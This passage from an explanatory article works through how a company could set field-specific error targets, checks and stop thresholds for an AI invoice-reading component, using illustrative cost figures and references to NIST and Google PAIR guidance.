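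NIST's *Manage*, a section of the framework's playbook, lists reasons to bypass or switch off a system, such as risks above the organisation's tolerance or problems that nobody can fix in time. It recommends choosing the thresholds for doing so in advance, keeping a backup, and telling buyers and users which risks remain.

Neither source gives an acceptable error rate. Google PAIR says that a recommender that is useful 60% of the time could be a success or a failure, depending on its purpose, and NIST leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance. NIST is now revising the framework. In August 2026 it also published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

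A small team could use Google's worksheet to find errors and NIST's list to make sure somebody has the authority to stop the system, but the team would still have to work out the numbers itself.

### Two fields with the same accuracy

Suppose the invoice component processes 10,000 invoices a month and reads each field correctly 99% of the time. It misreads 100 descriptions and 100 bank account numbers a month, or about 23 of each per week. All the costs and catch rates in this example are invented, but a company could measure its own.

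A wrong description puts an expense in the wrong category. Usually nobody notices, but occasionally an accountant spends a few minutes correcting it, so the average cost is $2. The 100 wrong descriptions cost $200 a month.

A wrong account number does more harm. In 80 of the 100 errors, the account doesn't exist, so the bank returns the money within days and the company pays again, which costs $50 each time. The other 20 payments go to somebody else's account. The average payment is $4,000, and the company recovers about half of it after spending $300 on staff time, so it loses an average of $2,300 on each one. The supplier notices only when the money is overdue. In total, the 100 errors cost $50,000 a month, or an average of $500 each. Account number errors therefore cost 250 times as much as errors in the other field, even though the system is equally accurate on both.

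The team can use the break-even formula to set a separate target for each field. If the component saves $0.20 of typing per description, the break-even error rate is 0.20 ÷ 2.20, or about 9%. The component's error rate is well below that. Checking descriptions would waste money, because even a $0.10 check on each invoice would cost $1,000 a month and save at most $200.

If the component saves $0.10 of typing per account number, the break-even error rate is 0.10 ÷ 500.10, or about one in 5,000. That rate allows two wrong payments a month, but the component would cause 100. Improving the model enough to meet this target might be very hard, so the team should look for a cheap check first.

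### Checking against supplier records

The company has account numbers on file for most of its suppliers. Ordinary code can compare each number the component reads with the one on file and hold the payment if they differ.

Suppose 9,600 of the invoices come from suppliers on file and 400 from new ones, and that 96 of the misread numbers are in the first group and 4 in the second. The code holds all 96, along with correct readings from suppliers who have changed banks, for a total of 195 invoices a month. A clerk looks at each one, at a cost of $3. The clerk corrects 92 of the misread numbers but takes the other 4 for genuine changes. With the 4 from new suppliers, 8 wrong payments remain. They cost $4,000 and the check costs $585, so the total falls from $50,000 to $4,585.

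Eight wrong payments a month is still four times the target, so the company adds a rule that someone must phone the supplier before paying any account that isn't on file. The rule requires about 504 calls a month at $3 each, with 400 for new suppliers, 100 for suppliers that have changed banks and 4 for the clerk's mistakes. If the calls catch 7 of the 8 remaining errors, one wrong payment a month is left, which meets the target.

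The seventh question, what happens without the component, changes the picture somewhat. In the medical studies that Garza and colleagues pooled, one person typing a form got about 0.29% of fields wrong. A clerk with that error rate would enter 29 wrong account numbers a month:

| Process | Wrong payments per month | Their cost | Typing and checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component alone | 100 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
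| Component and records check | 8 | $4,000 | $585 | $4,585 |
| Component, records check and calls | 1 | $500 | $2,097 | $2,597 |
| Clerk alone | 29 | $14,500 | $1,000 | $15,500 |
| Clerk, records check and calls | 0.3 | about $150 | about $2,900 | about $3,000 |

Without checks, the component is much worse than the clerk. Adding checks makes it slightly cheaper than the clerk, although it still causes more wrong payments. Most of the improvement comes from the checks, which the company could have introduced years ago without AI. A team that only compared results before and after the change would wrongly credit the component.

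The checks also prevent a loss that accuracy can't measure. If a fraudster sends a forged invoice with a new account number, the component may read it perfectly and the company will still pay the fraudster. The phone call prevents this as long as the clerk calls the number on file instead of the one on the invoice.

Many errors could still occur at once, for example if a large supplier redesigns its invoices and the component misreads the account number on every one. The code normally holds about 9 invoices per working day, so the team could stop automatic payments whenever it holds more than 30 in a day and have clerks type the numbers until someone finds the cause. The team could also stop automatic payments after five wrong payments in one month. If the true average is one a month, that would happen by chance only about once in 23 years.

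### A replacement for "98% accurate"

A vendor could truthfully call this component 98% accurate, because it reads both fields correctly on about 98% of invoices if the errors are independent. After a six-month trial, the team could write something more useful:

> We used the component on all 60,000 invoices that arrived from January to June. It misread 600 bank account numbers and, judging from a random sample of 2,000 invoices, about 600 descriptions. Our checks caught 594 of the wrong account numbers (99%) before payment. Of the other six payments, five bounced and one went to another company. We don't check descriptions. The errors that remained cost about $3,750 and the checks cost about $12,600. These figures apply to printed invoices, not handwritten ones, processed with the current model, up-to-date supplier records and a phone call to confirm every new account.

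This takes about half a minute to read and gives the number of cases, the errors by kind and severity, the share caught, the cost of the errors missed, and the conditions, so readers can check whether their own invoices are similar. A company that pays most of its suppliers only once would see that it couldn't use its records to catch many errors.

With six wrong payments in 60,000, the team can just conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below the target of two in 10,000. Three months would have been too short, because with three wrong payments in 30,000 the team could have ruled out only rates above about 2.6 in 10,000. The team also has to wait before counting June's errors, because a supplier won't complain until a payment is overdue.

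NIST is drafting a standard list of fields for public documentation about models and datasets, which could make vendors' statements easier to compare. But a vendor can't fill in the share of errors caught or the cost of an error, which are the most important parts here, because both depend on the buyer's checks and suppliers.

The statement also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability needs to define failure, describe the operating conditions and provide evidence. If the vendor replaces the model, the team will need new evidence.
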